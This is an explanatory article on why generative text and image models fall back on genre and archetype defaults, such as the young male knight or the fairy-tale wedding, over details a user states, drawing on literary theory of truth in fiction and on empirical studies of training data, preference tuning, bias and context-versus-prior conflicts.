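# When Genre and Archetype Defaults Override Stated Details in AI Fiction and Images

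## Stated details, defaults and overrides

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text or pictures after training on a very large collection of existing ones. Its output tends to follow the patterns in that collection, where knights tend to be young men and fairy tales tend to end with a wedding. These patterns are useful because they fill in details the user leaves out. They cause trouble when a user asks for a character who breaks the pattern and the model produces the usual character anyway. Researchers have studied this problem much more closely in pictures than in fiction, and they have studied social stereotypes, such as the male doctor, more than genre.

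### How the two kinds of model work

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, usually a likely one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. After "The knight lifted", for example, both "his" and "her" are plausible, and a description of the knight some pages earlier affects the choice only by changing their probabilities. The model's own sentences also change these probabilities, and there are more of them as the story grows. The basic design has no separate character sheet for checking the result.

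Most research on image generators concerns diffusion models. In training, a diffusion model is given captioned pictures with random noise mixed in and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise it estimates, and repeats this, often a few dozen times, until a clean image remains. A network called a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the denoising network uses at every step to steer the image toward the prompt. The broad layout settles in the early steps, before the fine detail. Some newer generators instead produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text.

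### Prior, context and default

The *prior* is the likelihood a model assigns to each attribute from training, before it takes a particular stated detail into account. The *context* is everything the model receives at the time of use, including the user's prompt and any hidden instructions. A *stated detail* is an attribute that the user names, such as a character's age or job. A *default* is what the model produces for an attribute that the prompt leaves open. Users can observe a default by asking for "a knight" a hundred times and counting how often each attribute appears. The prior is harder to observe, and it can differ from the default, for instance when a service adds words to the prompt without telling the user.

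The most important sources of defaults here are genre conventions and archetypes. A *genre convention* is a feature that works in a genre usually share, like the happy ending of a romance. An *archetype* is a recurring character type with expected traits, like the wise old mentor. An *override* is an output that shows the default instead of a stated detail that contradicts it.

Suppose a user asks for a fairy tale about a knight who is a short woman of sixty, wears a hearing aid and is unmarried when the story ends. The user also wants her portrait. Her sex, age and height go against the archetype, and the ending goes against the genre. The hearing aid is slightly different because fairy tales have no convention about knights' hearing, but hearing aids don't appear in them. The user leaves many other details unspecified, including her name, her horse and the colour of her eyes.

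Filling in attributes that the prompt leaves open is different from overriding stated ones. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, make this distinction for image models. They call it misalignment when a model misrenders a requested detail, and hallucination when it adds something unrequested, such as oranges in a bowl of apples, a leash between "a man and a dog", or a male figure in a white coat for "a doctor". Under their definition, if the prompt names an object without attributes, any attribute in the picture that the prompt does not imply counts as a hallucination.

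Taken literally, that covers too much, because a picture of a doctor has to show some clothing and every choice would qualify. The paper is a position paper without experiments, but its examples rely on the word "consistently", and consistency is probably the useful idea. One male doctor shows only that the model filled in an unstated detail, but a thousand out of a thousand reveal a default. A single picture is enough to establish a contradiction, since if the user asked for a woman and got a man, that picture is wrong whatever the other 999 show.

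### Ways to get the knight wrong

The commission can fail in at least four ways, and one output can combine several of them.

| Failure | In the tale | In the portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion to the default | The knight is a young man, or she marries a prince on the last page | A tall young man in armour |
| Omission | The hearing aid never comes up | Her ears are in plain view, with no hearing aid |
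| Trait moved to another character | The king wears the hearing aid | A woman of sixty stands beside a young knight |
| Nominal compliance | The narrator calls her sixty, but she behaves, and others treat her, as a lad on his first quest | Grey hair around the face of a woman of twenty-five |

Reversion and omission are easier to tell apart in prose than in pictures. A story can leave out the knight's age, but a portrait that shows her face has to make her look some age. If the portrait shows her ear without a hearing aid, the model has both omitted the detail and reverted to the default. If a helmet covers her ears, nobody can tell whether the model dropped the detail.

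A model may also revert to an archetype other than the knight. Fairy tales have archetypes for old women, such as the witch and the fairy godmother, so a model could respond to "woman of sixty" by producing a kindly adviser who hands the sword to somebody younger. This still replaces a stated detail, that she is the knight, with a default.

Nominal compliance is the hardest of the four to judge. A critic who objects that no woman of sixty could climb the tower is applying a default about women of sixty, since nothing in the commission specifies her strength. Contradictions are better signs, such as the heroine overhearing a whisper across the great hall while her hearing aid lies at the bottom of the moat. Another rough test is to replace "sixty" with "twenty" and see whether any other sentence would have to change. This test isn't conclusive either, because some users will want an older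 heroine whose age makes no difference.

### How readers settle what is true in a story

Human readers also combine what an author states with what they already expect, and philosophers and literary theorists have tried to write down the rule. In *Possible Worlds*, the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan (2012) gives it as the principle of minimal departure, which holds that readers imagine a fictional world as close as possible to the real one and change only what the text requires. If a story mentions a winged horse, they picture an ordinary horse with wings. In *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, Ryan gives the example that nobody imagines Charles Bovary with one leg, because Flaubert would have mentioned it.

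Ryan's principle restates a formal account that the philosopher David Lewis gave in *Truth in fiction* (1978). An *f*-world is a possible world where somebody tells the story *f* as known fact. Under Lewis's Analysis 1, a statement is true in *f* if some *f*-world where it holds differs less from our world, on balance, than every *f*-world where it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) illustrates this with Sherlock Holmes's liver. Conan Doyle never mentions it, but Holmes has one, because a detective without a liver would be a gratuitous change from our world. Whether the liver is of average size is indeterminate.

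Lewis also considered dropping the comparison, so that only what holds in every *f*-world counts as true in the fiction. That would suit people who refuse to read anything into a text, but García-Carpintero points out in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that it leaves fictional worlds far too sparse, so some source of defaults is necessary.

The real world is not always the right source of defaults. In one Holmes story a snake climbs down a bell-rope, but the species Doyle probably had in mind cannot climb ropes. Under Analysis 1, Holmes therefore bungled the case, which readers don't accept. Lewis's Analysis 2 replaces the actual world with the beliefs that the author's community openly shared. This fixes the snake case, but Friend objects in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* that shared belief would make it true in many old works that women are inferior to men, even where the story takes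 no position. The objection is also relevant to generative models, because their defaults come from what people have written and drawn, not from a survey of the facts.

Neither analysis accounts well for genre. In a typical zombie story the zombies stumble rather than run, although no fact about the world determines how the undead walk. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) later allowed other stories to contribute to what is true in a story. A dragon named Scrulch breathes fire partly because dragons in other tales do. Ryan calls the accumulated expectations of a genre a "generic landscape". The landscape of fairy tales includes dragons, witches and everlasting love between heroes and princesses. The landscape of chivalric romance leaves out inns and money, which is why Don Quixote sees no reason to carry money. Readers still rely on ordinary knowledge as well. Friend observes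 that readers of "The Frog Prince" easily work out why the princess runs away from the frog, although no fairy-tale convention explains it.

Theorists disagree about how much readers should fill in when a story leaves details out. Lubomír Doležel held that a fictional world is incomplete, so there is no fact about how many children Lady Macbeth had. This disagreement is about unstated details. When the author does state a detail, it normally overrides whatever readers would otherwise have assumed.

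Stated details are not always true in a story. Readers of *Lolita* do not believe Humbert Humbert's account of a willing partner, because he is an unreliable narrator. Some stories also contradict themselves, as Doyle's do about whether Watson's war wound is in his shoulder or his leg. Lewis first proposed to count something as true in such a story only if it holds in every consistent fragment. He later preferred to count it as true if it holds in at least one, because the stricter method discards things the author explicitly wrote.

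Because of this rule, omitting a stated detail can have the same effect as overriding it. Readers of the finished fairy tale have never seen the commission, so if the text doesn't mention the hearing aid, they will apply minimal departure and picture a knight without one.

### Why a stated detail is a stipulation

Lewis's definition considers only worlds in which the story is true and ranks them by their closeness to reality. It excludes any world in which the story is false, even one more ordinary than every *f*-world. Defaults therefore have no weight against an explicit and reliable statement, and apply only to what it leaves open.

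If a chronicle reports that a short woman of sixty won a medieval tournament, a historian may reasonably suspect a copying error, because copying errors were more common than such champions. The user cannot be mistaken about the knight in the commission, because no real knight exists for the description to get wrong. Ryan takes the general point from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argues that dogs would have tails even if nobody had ever thought so, but that a merely possible state of affairs depends entirely on somebody representing it. The user's sentence stipulates that the knight is a woman of sixty, so the rarity of such knights in the training data is no reason to doubt it.

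The exception for unreliable narrators does not apply to prompts either, because the user who requests a story is not a narrator within it. A prompt can still contain typing errors, jokes or contradictions, but an unusual detail is not a sign of any of these.

People find this rule easier to accept than to apply. Friend describes a 1998 experiment in which Graesser, Kassler and colleagues gave participants chapters of *Einstein's Dreams*, a novel in which time runs in a circle, runs backwards or stands still. Most readers correctly judged inferences that fitted ordinary time, but readers without literary training did no better than chance on inferences that depended on the altered time. Those readers had the stated premise in front of them but failed to carry it through to its consequences, much like a model that keeps the label "sixty" but loses what follows from it. This looks more like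 nominal compliance than reversion.

### When the genre word is part of the prompt

An override can be a conflict between two parts of the same prompt, as well as between the prompt and the model's prior. The user who typed "unmarried" also typed "fairy tale" and "knight", and those words are context too. The expectation of a wedding is weak until "fairy tale" appears in the prompt, so "unmarried" competes with that phrase and everything the model learned to associate with it in training.

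A single word can affect human readers too. In *The literary genre effect*, participants read one of two stories that were identical except for one word, which marked the story as science fiction or as realism. Readers of the science-fiction version put more effort into working out what kind of world the story was set in, but no more into understanding the plot or the characters' minds.

The user wrote both the genre word and the stated details, and a model can usually satisfy both. By naming a genre, the user asks for what is typical wherever they haven't said otherwise, and here they have specified some details. Friend holds that a work's departures from reality stay local. For example, facts about space travel may not hold in a comic novel whose characters have ordinary psychology. In the commission, "unmarried" rules out the wedding but not the dragon, and "sixty" changes the knight's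 age but not her armour, so the result is still a fairy tale. A request for a short woman who towers over everyone at court would be a true conflict, because no tale could satisfy it.

The hearing aid is less clear-cut. By Analysis 2, there are no computers in "Little Red Riding Hood", and the same reasoning keeps battery-powered devices out of fairy tales unless the story includes one. A writer could stay within the genre by giving the knight a brass ear trumpet, which is arguably a hearing aid. Some users would be delighted, but for those who wanted to see the device they wear themselves, the trumpet would still override the detail they asked for.

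## How training gives models default characters

Models pick up defaults at more than one stage of training. In pre-training, a language model learns from a large body of existing text. Developers then adjust it in post-training so that it follows instructions and gives answers people like. The data used in these stages explains much of what models produce when a prompt leaves a detail unspecified, but some of the strongest defaults in current AI fiction are rare in every kind of training data that researchers have checked.

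### Words and pictures that occur together

In pre-training, a language model predicts the next token in existing text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely next time. If most passages about knights continue with "he", the model learns to give "he" a high probability after "knight".

Models pick up looser associations in the same way. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) give the example that a model trained mostly on American text probably links the word "fjord" with cruises and the film *Frozen*, whereas one trained on a fjord town's local newspaper might link it with ferries and fishing. They also note that Wikipedia's biographies of men concentrate on careers and those of women on families, so a model that learns from Wikipedia can end up with a sharper contrast between men and women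 than their real lives would support.

Researchers have measured how closely gender bias in image models follows the training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the apparent gender of some 200 million people in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, then counted how often each gender appeared alongside particular categories in the captions. A straight-line fit from these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two models trained on the collection, Stable Diffusion (an image generator) and CLIP (which scores how well a picture matches a caption). The fit is a correlation, and it leaves 30–40% of the bias unexplained. The labels cover gender and race or ethnicity, so it's still a guess that models learn to associate a phrase like "fairy tale" with dragons and weddings in the same way.

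### What captions leave out

People leave out details they expect others to assume, which researchers call reporting bias. This makes co-occurrence a less reliable guide to the world than it would be if people described everything they saw. Flaubert didn't need to mention that Charles Bovary had two legs, and people who write captions also leave out what seems obvious. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) cites an earlier finding about Flickr30k, a set of photographs with written descriptions. The descriptions typically call a white baby just "a baby" and mention race only if the baby is Black or Asian.

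A model that learns from such captions sees the plain word "baby" next to many pictures of white babies, which helps make white the default. It rarely sees the word "white" next to those pictures, so the word may work less well when a user types it in a prompt. This effect on prompts is a hypothesis. Fraser and colleagues suggested only that reporting bias might explain why some expected stereotypes failed to appear in their generated portraits, and they didn't test that explanation.

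If the hypothesis is right, models should have more difficulty with words for ordinary attributes than with words for unusual ones. Someone who captions a photograph of a sixty-year-old woman in armour will probably mention her age or sex, so such pictures should have useful labels, and any difficulty in depicting her would come from how few of them there are.

### How preference tuning narrows the range

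After pre-training, a language model can continue a story in many ways, including strange and bad ones. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The next stage is preference tuning, in which people, or models used in their place, compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

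The comparisons can unintentionally favour familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a *typicality bias* in human ratings, a systematic preference for familiar text over novel alternatives. If two stories are equally good, the more familiar one wins more often, and training on many such comparisons shifts the model toward familiar stories.

A simplified calculation shows how raters' mild preference for typical responses could have a large effect. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of a response $y$ before tuning, and $r(y)$ the score raters give it. Preference tuning commonly balances a high score against staying close to the original model. At the best balance, the new probability of each response is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose several responses are equally good, but raters also reward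 typicality by adding $\alpha \log p(y)$ to the score. The new probability of each is then proportional to $p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. For any positive $\alpha$ the exponent is greater than one, so tuning shifts probability from the less likely of these responses to the more likely ones.

Suppose an untuned model makes its knight a young man 60% of the time, a young woman 30% and a woman of sixty 10%. With an exponent of two, the shares become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The model can still produce the older woman, but a user who doesn't specify the knight's age or sex will rarely see her.

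There is good evidence that post-training narrows output. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, summarise an experiment by Liu that compared the training stages. Variety survived supervised fine-tuning but fell under DPO. For 40–79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, the tuned models' answers all meant the same thing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, compares models before and after instruction training and also traces the narrowing to post-training. Hamilton (2024) reported an early sign of it in fiction in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, finding that gpt-3.5-turbo was worse than GPT-2 or GPT-3 at taking on the voices of different authors.

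These comparisons isolate the effect of a training stage, but not of typicality bias, because much else changes during that stage. Isolating the raters' preference for familiar text would require pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in familiarity. Mozo Quesada and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues with identifying typicality bias as a root cause.

### The lighthouse keeper

One very strong default is hard to explain as an exaggeration of something common. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five minimal prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 resulting stories, 51.2% contained a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% used at least one of 11 words, including "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker".

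"Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. OLMo 3, one of the four models, has public training data, and the name was also rare in the web text used to pre-train it. In the fiction within OLMo 3's post-training data, the name occurred 52.7 times per million words, which is higher but still far too low to explain the rate in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data contained any of the 11 words.

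The words were more common in the later stages, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Small datasets may therefore have a disproportionate effect when a powerful tuning method uses them. Hamilton and Mimno also speculate that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both plentiful in the post-training stories, and toward whatever seems safest, but they leave the cause open. Nobody has shown that a model trained without those 3,053 stories would stop writing about Elias, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues go further than the evidence when they describe this work as tracing the pattern to its source documents.

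### Characters and plots

As with the lighthouse stories, most of the prompts below left the measured attribute open, so the results are defaults and not overrides.

Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for genre in *CASPER in the Machine*. They collected 200 human stories from an online writers' forum, 50 in each of four genres, and had a language model turn each story into a writing prompt. Eight models then wrote 4,400 stories from these prompts and the genre labels. A classifier sorted every protagonist on eight pairs of opposed categories from literary theory. The category closest to an archetype is "stylised", which covers characters who are idealised, exaggerated or built on a conventional pattern, such as the sage with the long beard. Its opposite is "natural".

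The models' protagonists were more often stylised than the human writers' protagonists, and they changed more over the course of the story. Most of their stories also reached a clear resolution, while most of the human-written protagonists' stories did not. Stylised characters were most common in science fiction and fantasy and rare in domestic stories, and romance protagonists were almost always consistent and easy to read. This shows that a genre label can change a model's default character, though human writers also adapt their characters to the genre.

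Small differences in this study deserve little weight, because expert readers agreed only moderately on how to label a test set (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The defaults also varied when the researchers reran the same prompts. Only 3% of prompts gave the same result every time for whether the character's story was resolved, and 30% did for stylisation.

Brei and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-4o mini, but newer models also tend to write neat stories. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports on StoryScope, a study of more than 50,000 stories by five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models favoured tidy plots with a single thread. Narrators explained the theme outright in 77% of the models' stories, compared with 52% of stories by human authors.

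Rettberg and Wigers found a default that covers the whole plot. They asked gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, prompting it for a "potential" American, Norwegian or Angolan story, for example. In the usual American story, a woman returns from the big city to her small home town, learns that it is losing touch with its history, organises a community event and decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories, the protagonist is more likely to meet spirits in the forest, and in one Ghanaian story smartphones threaten tradition, but a festival or similar event still resolves the problem. Some Indian protagonists leave their village for an education, and many of them return.

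Romance was almost absent from these stories, so the expected wedding in the knight's tale is unlikely to come from this default plot. The wedding would have to come from what the model associates with the words "fairy tale". Rettberg and Wigers studied only one model, and their prompts named a country rather than a genre.

### Names

Names are easy to count and usually have little effect on the plot, so they show clearly how far a default can dominate. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave 20 models five simple pictures, or a list of what the pictures showed, and asked for a story that used them in order. The 44,782 stories cover four languages and eight ways of handling names, including letting the model choose freely.

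With free choice, a model's favourite name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters on average. The researchers also calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, that chance is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

It averaged 7.3%. The popularity of names among real people doesn't explain this. Leo was the top name in both the French stories and the French birth register, but 16.6% of the characters had the name, compared with 0.7% of the births.

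Telling a model to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning the 20 names it used most reduced repetition, but models began to repeat other names, as Google's Gemma did with Hemlock. The ban also led models to use more invented names. In English, the share of characters whose first name appears in official records of real names fell from 52.2% to 20.2%.

In the most effective method, the model wrote the story with blanks for the names and then proposed five sets of names, each with a probability, and a program chose one set. Even when the program ignored how often a name had appeared before, the method cut the chance of a shared name by 89% on average. Using blanks and then asking for one set of names had no such effect. The models could evidently supply many other names but rarely did when asked for a single answer.

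### Gender

A writer in English can leave an animal's gender unstated by repeating a noun such as "the pig" instead of using a pronoun. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the opening of a story in which an animal says, in the first person, that it must go somewhere. They varied the animal and the destination, collected 23,800 continuations and checked which pronouns referred to the animal. They compared the results with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people, recruited through the online magazine *The Pudding*, completed almost the same story.

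| Author of the continuation | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral pronoun or animal's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% |
| People surveyed | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

On average the models made 40.6% of the animals masculine and 2.2% feminine. The people in the survey saw only a version set at a river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, where the feminine share was 2.8%, against 13.4% for people. When they chose a gender, the models chose masculine 95% of the time and people about 75%. Bears were feminine in 8 of 3,400 stories.

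Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers train models to use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. The large gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which come from the same company, suggests that post-training has some influence, although their pre-training data may also differ. If they are right, neutral wording for animals has replaced feminine wording much more thoroughly than it has replaced masculine wording.

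A default can also depend on who the story is for. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories of 100–200 words, changing only whether the listener was a daughter or a son while keeping the storyteller and the family's country of origin the same. They analysed 62,873 stories using standard word lists for agency (acting and achieving) and communion (warmth and connection to others). Compared with stories for daughters, stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words. They also had 18.9% more words for assertiveness and 14.4% fewer for sociability.

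With all models pooled, sons got more agency words and fewer communion words for each of the 35 countries and 12 storytellers. The difference was small. Agency words rose from 32.1 to 34.9 per thousand, less than half a word in a 150-word story, so no parent would notice it in a single story.

Word counts are also a rough measure of what a story is like. Three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgements matched the counts fairly well for communion (a correlation of 0.67) but poorly for agency (0.25). The counts covered every character, and the hero's gender may differ from the listener's. The study therefore shows that models choose different words in stories for girls and stories for boys, but it is much weaker evidence that they write different heroes.

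### How one stated detail changes the other defaults

A stated detail can also shift the defaults for whatever the prompt leaves open. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) tested this with personality traits, using 148,082 simple stories from five models. Some prompts set no conditions. Others asked for one, two or six attributes drawn from 25 traits, such as "caring" or "manipulative", and three types of ending. For each story, the researchers subtracted the female share of gendered words from the male share.

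Without any conditions, GPT-4o's gap was 0.43, or about 72% male words and 28% female. Adding one trait that psychologists have found to be stereotypically feminine moved the gap by an average of 0.21 toward female, but male words still led. A stereotypically masculine trait moved it by 0.10 toward male. Two traits of the same kind had a stronger effect than one, and a mixed pair roughly cancelled out.

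Across the models, stories shifted in the direction the psychological literature predicts 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The method counts gendered words in the whole story, so it shows that traits and gender are associated within a story, but not that a model assigns a gender to the character who has the trait. For example, it cannot show whether the caring character was the woman.

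*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) studied the protagonist directly and on a larger scale. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as being a senior, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 attribute values, 36 situations, 10 languages and 23 models produced about 650,000 stories. Three language models then extracted the protagonist's other attributes. The researchers recorded an association when specifying one attribute made another at least twice as common as it was overall and the difference was statistically significant.

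Le Jeune and colleagues found 1,580 associations. Many are harmless, but a panel of 247 people in Britain rated about 15% as harmful stereotypes. In all 23 models, non-binary characters disproportionately worked in the arts, and in 12 models Jewish characters disproportionately worked in finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half the models, which the researchers attribute to shared training data and similar tuning methods. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages.

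One of the harmless associations is that seniors are retired. When a model writes an older character as retired, it follows the prompt on her age and fills in her working life from what usually goes with that age. It could likewise keep the knight at sixty but assume she is retired, which would be one way she ends up as a kindly adviser who hands her sword to somebody younger.

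## How a language model weighs the prompt against what it has learned

Telling a language model that a knight is sixty changes the probabilities of what it writes next, but doesn't rule out other ages as it would for a human reader. The change may be too small to outweigh what the model learned about knights. Researchers have studied this mostly with short factual questions, such as telling a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asking it for the capital. They have studied it much less in fiction.

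### Prior odds and evidence

The simplest description is Bayes' rule written in odds. The odds of an attribute are the probability that it appears divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. The rule is

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The prior odds reflect training and everything in the prompt except the stated detail. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that detail as evidence. It is how many times more likely the user's words would be if the story that followed had the attribute than if it lacked it.

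Suppose the words "fairy tale" and "knight" make a sixty-year-old heroine 2% likely, which is odds of 1 to 49, and the word "sixty" multiplies those odds by 20. (These numbers are invented.) The posterior odds are 20 to 49, so she appears about 29% of the time. The detail has made her about 14 times as likely, but the model still gets her age wrong in about seven tales out of ten. To make her 90% likely, or odds of 9 to 1, the detail would have to multiply the odds by 9 × 49 = 441. If the genre alone had made her 20% likely, multiplying the odds by 36 would be enough.

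A reader who treats the user's words as a stipulation in effect gives them an infinite likelihood ratio, so the prior makes no difference. A language model has to learn its ratio from existing text, where authors sometimes forget their own descriptions and blurbs misdescribe books. That ratio is probably large for most details, but it is finite, so a strong enough prior can outweigh what the prompt says.

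The odds can describe a network's output well even if the network doesn't carry out this calculation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) provides some evidence that they do. Activation steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state to push its output toward a concept. When the researchers steered models more strongly toward a persona, the share of matching behaviour rose along an S-shaped curve, as it would if each equal increase in strength added a constant to the logarithm of the odds.

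Because the curve is S-shaped, adding the same emphasis to a prompt can do a lot to fix an override or almost nothing, depending on where the model starts. In the invented example, one piece of evidence worth 20 to 1 raises the probability from 2% to 29%. A second, independent piece of the same strength raises it to 89%, and a third to just over 99%.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two ways to measure how much a prompt influences a model's answer. In one of their examples, the prompt contains the statement that Harry hugged Voldemort, followed by a question about how friendly the two are. A model trained on a lot of text about this pair should change its answer less than it would for Susie and Alia, who have no such history in its training data.

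The *persuasion score* of a context $c$ measures how much it changes the probabilities of the model's answers to a question about an entity $e$. If an answer $a$ has probability $P_0(a)$ without the context and $P_c(a)$ with it, the score is

$$\psi(c,e)=\sum_a P_c(a)\,\log\frac{P_c(a)}{P_0(a)}.$$

In this formula, $c$ is only the text before the question, which is narrower than the usual meaning of context in this field. The score is zero if that text changes nothing, and it is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Raising the probability of the sixty-year-old knight from 2% to 29% scores 0.55 nats, and raising it from 2% to 90% scores 3.2.

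The *susceptibility score* of an entity is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$\chi(e)=\sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,e).$$

Du and colleagues tested both scores on 122 relations from the YAGO database, such as a country's official language. For each relation, they used 50 real entities, 50 that GPT-4 invented, and 600 contexts built from templates. A third of the contexts were plain statements, a third began with a word like "Definitely", and a third were negated. They asked each question in two yes-or-no forms and two open forms. They ran the tests on six models from Pythia, a family of open research models. The six ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). To save computation, they looked only at the probabilities of the next token.

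Statements that mentioned the entity were more persuasive than those that didn't. Depending on the model, the difference was significant for 95–100% of relations with open questions and 83–100% with yes-or-no questions. Assertive wording increased persuasiveness mainly with yes-or-no questions. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility was also lower for entities that appeared more often with their answers in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

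Familiarity makes a model harder to persuade, but it leaves a lot unexplained. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) used a related score and found that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its popularity did. If fiction works similarly, counting sixty-year-old knights in the training data would not be enough to predict how often a model overrides a prompt that asks for one.

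Persuasion scores are also easy to misread. In a small test of gender bias, Du and colleagues found that contexts giving men stereotypically feminine traits moved the model more than contexts giving women masculine ones. The larger score for men may mean only that the model's initial assumptions were further from the context, so it isn't clear evidence that models follow counter-stereotypical requests about men more readily. The score also doesn't record the direction of the change. If "sixty" turns the knight into a kindly adviser, the score may be high even though the user got the wrong character.

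Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, added the missing direction. Their *targeted persuasion score* measures how much closer the context brings the model to a target distribution $\sigma$ that the researcher chooses:

$$\rho=W\big(p(\cdot\mid q),\sigma\big)-W\big(p(\cdot\mid cq),\sigma\big).$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest total penalty for turning one distribution into another by moving probability between answers. The researcher sets the penalty for each move. If only the exact target counts, the score is the rise in the target's probability, which is 0.27 when the probability that the knight is sixty rises from 2% to 29%.

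The score can also account for how far apart two answers are. Suppose a model makes every knight twenty by default and fifty when the prompt says "sixty". The exact-match version gives a score of zero because no knight is sixty. If distance is instead measured as the difference in years divided by 40, the distance to the target falls from 1 to 0.25, giving a score of 0.75. This better reflects the change in the model's output, although a user who wanted a woman of sixty may not care that the model came closer.

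The new score can detect effects that don't show in the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 models ten film reviews, nine good and one bad, and asked for a rating from 0 to 9. The bad review had more influence at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle, but this pattern appeared only in the probabilities, not in the ratings. In another test, they added detailed expert definitions to a prompt for placing political sentences on a left-to-right scale. The average score was below 0.02 and the effect varied from one sentence to the next, which suggests that a longer description does not always have more influence.

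### Wording and surrounding text

Estimates of how often a model sticks to a stored fact vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two well-known results. In one experiment, models kept the stored answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage. In the other, models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was a fluent argument for a false answer. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence in the prompt.

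Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested this on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their basic prompt stated a false capital and then asked what the capital was. Changing the text around the false statement had large and sometimes opposite effects.

| Change to the prompt | Effect |
|---|---|
| A fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaces the bare statement | All 31 models follow the prompt more often, by a median of 19 percentage points |
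| The statement appears twice | Every Pythia model follows it 85–97% of the time |
| 128 tokens about plant cells separate the statement from the question | Pythia-2.8B follows the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%, but Ministral-3 Base 3B does so 39 points less often |
| True statements about other capitals separate the statement from the question | Nearly all Pythia models follow the false statement less often |
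| "Of course, the capital of Poland is" replaces the question | Qwen3-14B gives the stored answer 95% of the time, up from 0% |

A detail stated in the prompt doesn't change the odds of an answer by a fixed factor. The same model can rely almost entirely on a false capital given for Poland or almost ignore it, depending on a phrase such as "of course" that adds no information about Poland. In the training data, "of course" presumably tends to precede common knowledge.

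The true statements about other capitals are the closest parallel to genre, because together they set up a pattern that the false statement breaks. A prompt full of castles, dragons and princes might similarly weaken the influence of the one detail that doesn't belong in a fairy tale, but the experiment didn't include stories.

Larger models relied on stored facts more often overall. Post-training made the Qwen3 models rely on stored facts less, by about 13 points on average, but the Ministral-3 Instruct models more, by about 21. Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models text without the formatting that chat services add, so the figures may not match how these models behave in a conversation.

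### Recall and copying inside the network

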